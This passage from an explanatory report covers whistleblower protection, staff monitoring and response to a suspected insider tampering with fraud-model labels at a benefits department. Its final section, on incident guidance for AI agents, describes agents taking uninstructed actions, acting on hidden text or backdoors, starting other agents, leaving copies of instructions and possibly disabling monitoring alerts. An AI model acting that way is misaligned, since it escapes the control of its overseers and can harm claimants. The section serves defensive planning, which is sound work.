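The law separates the two cases, but on different grounds in different places:

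- **United States.** Federal employees have protection if they reasonably believe they are revealing lawbreaking, gross waste, abuse of authority or a serious danger to the public. The protection doesn't cover public disclosure of classified information or of anything that a statute specifically forbids them to reveal, though they can take such concerns to an inspector general. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to flight security, because only an agency regulation, not a statute, had prohibited it.
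- **United Kingdom.** A worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty or another listed wrong. Telling the employer or an official regulator is much safer than telling a newspaper, which has to meet stricter tests. A disclosure that is itself a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act, has no protection.
- **European Union.** The 2019 whistleblowing directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas. They are generally not liable for how they obtained the information unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right.

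The rules on monitoring differ too. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld a police force's search of an officer's messages on a work pager because the search had a work-related purpose and was not excessive. Many agencies also warn staff at login to expect no privacy. European law is stricter on employers. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. It told national courts to consider whether the employer gave notice, had a good reason and could have used a less intrusive method. UK and EU data protection law also requires monitoring to be proportionate, and normally allows secret monitoring only in exceptional cases.

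People who run insider threat programmes reply that they aim to prevent harm rather than collect suspects. CISA recommends identifying and managing threats before worrying behaviour becomes an incident, which can mean getting help for someone in debt or distress. Its January 2026 guidance recommends a team of human resources staff, lawyers and security staff, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, which advises companies on such programmes. The team should share personal information only with people who need it. The 2011 executive order behind the US programme forbids using the programme to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing.

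These are good rules, but the Food and Drug Administration captured its scientists' messages even though they too had legal protection. A team of lawyers and personnel staff may also report to the manager the whistleblower is complaining about. Any search of an employee's messages should need approval from someone independent of that manager.

The objections are much weaker against logging who opens claimants' records, because claimants have privacy too and had no choice about giving the department their data. The benefits department should log all access to case files, tell staff it does so, and read an individual's emails only when it already has a specific reason.

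### Responding to a suspected insider

CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) sets out a standard procedure for security incidents at US civilian agencies. The same basic steps apply to insiders, but a suspect inside the agency may know the investigators and have access to the logs they use.

Suppose the monthly comparison of labels shows that one data scientist's account has changed the labels on 300 old cases from "fraud" to "honest". She may have falsified them, someone else may have used her login, or the changes may be genuine corrections.

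The department should preserve the evidence before asking her about it. A small group copies the following to storage that the technical team can't reach: the logs, both versions of the labels, the training code and every model released since the changes. It also records a hash of each file. If the case involves the assistant, the group saves its prompt, the documents it retrieved and the answers it gave, because asking the same question again may produce a different answer. The group asks the supplier to keep any logs that would otherwise expire. The 12 data scientists can read the department's logs and could see the group's searches there, so the group should work on a copy.

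When an outsider is using a stolen account, the department can close it at once and tell its owner. Speed matters even more when AI runs the attack, and CISA has called for faster containment of such intrusions (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). Suspending an employee, however, alerts her and her colleagues that something is wrong, so the timing depends on what she could still destroy. The data scientist's changes are easy to reverse, and the department can pause new model releases for a day or two while it copies the evidence. An administrator who could delete the only backup should lose access first, even if that destroys some evidence.

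As with a leaver, the department has to change the keys and shared passwords she knows. It also has to close her open sessions and remote connections, and stop any programs running under her name. The suspension should be on full pay, and the department should describe it as a precaution, because the suspicion may be wrong. She needs a fair chance to explain the changes.

Next, the department restores a model from before the tampering. If the attacker was an outsider, investigators can start from the first login. An insider has had access since her first day, so investigators have to check all her changes, possibly over several years. If they find that the earliest false label dates from 3 March, the department can put the 2 March model back into use the same afternoon. It should then correct the labels and train a new model, because the old one was not trained on recent fraud.

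Restoring the model doesn't correct the decisions that the tampered one influenced. Suppose the tampered model scored 300,000 claims, and the department runs the restored model on all of them and gets a different result for 1,100. The tampered model had passed 1,000 of these and sent the other 100 to investigators. Officials should start with the 100, because some of those people may have lost payments they were entitled to. A different result doesn't prove that a decision was wrong, so an official has to look at each of the 1,100 claims.

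Under UK and EU law, the department must then tell the people affected without undue delay if a personal data breach puts them at high risk. It normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Breaches include unlawful changes to data as well as leaks, so false fraud labels may count. In insider cases, notifying someone by letter can be dangerous. If a caseworker looked up a former partner who had fled from him, the department should phone her on a number he doesn't have and help her plan for her safety. Police may ask for a short delay to avoid alerting the suspect, but the department has to weigh that against her safety.

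### When an AI agent causes the incident

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its instructions. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that use them. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of how they apply to an agent in the benefits department.

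| Stage | Practices | In the benefits department |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. readiness of staff and organisation | Let the agent contact only approved systems; rehearse switching it off |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. test and secure the monitors | Flag changes to claims nobody asked about; make sure the agent can't disable the alert |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. stop the activity | Save what the agent read and did; withdraw its credentials |
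| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Remove the permission it misused; restart with a few caseworkers |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. notify government; 10. share information publicly | Tell claimants and any other body whose systems the agent reached |

The practices cover "uninstructed" actions, which neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. If an agent stops a payment because of hidden text in a claimant's letter, or because of a deliberate backdoor, the agencies treat the action as instructed and count it as an attack on the agent. The department can't tell which kind of incident it has unless it kept the documents the agent read.

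Stopping an agent is simpler than suspending an employee, because an agent has no reputation or right to a hearing. But the agent may have started other agents or left copies of instructions elsewhere, so the practices advise operators to find and restrict the ways it could do this in advance. Switching it off could also take a tool away from 6,000 caseworkers. Saul suggests deciding beforehand what can be isolated without stopping the service, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

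The agencies also recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The delay before Services Australia's security team saw OpenAI's email shows that public bodies need such a channel even if they run no agents themselves.

Monitoring is probably the hardest part to put into practice. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance warns against relying only on AI to monitor other AI. Yet Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress that leading developers do almost exactly that, because there is too much data for people to read. The benefits department would have the same problem with its agent's 26.4 million tasks a year. People could review every large payment change and a random sample of the rest, while software does the first check on everything else.

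Under the guidance, executives should also take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing the risks. General advice on AI incidents is still incomplete. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from November, lists the work still to be done: updating the institute's main incident response guide, collecting evidence, and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. Until those responsibilities are clarified, a public body should define them in its contract, including how quickly the supplier must hand over an agent's logs.
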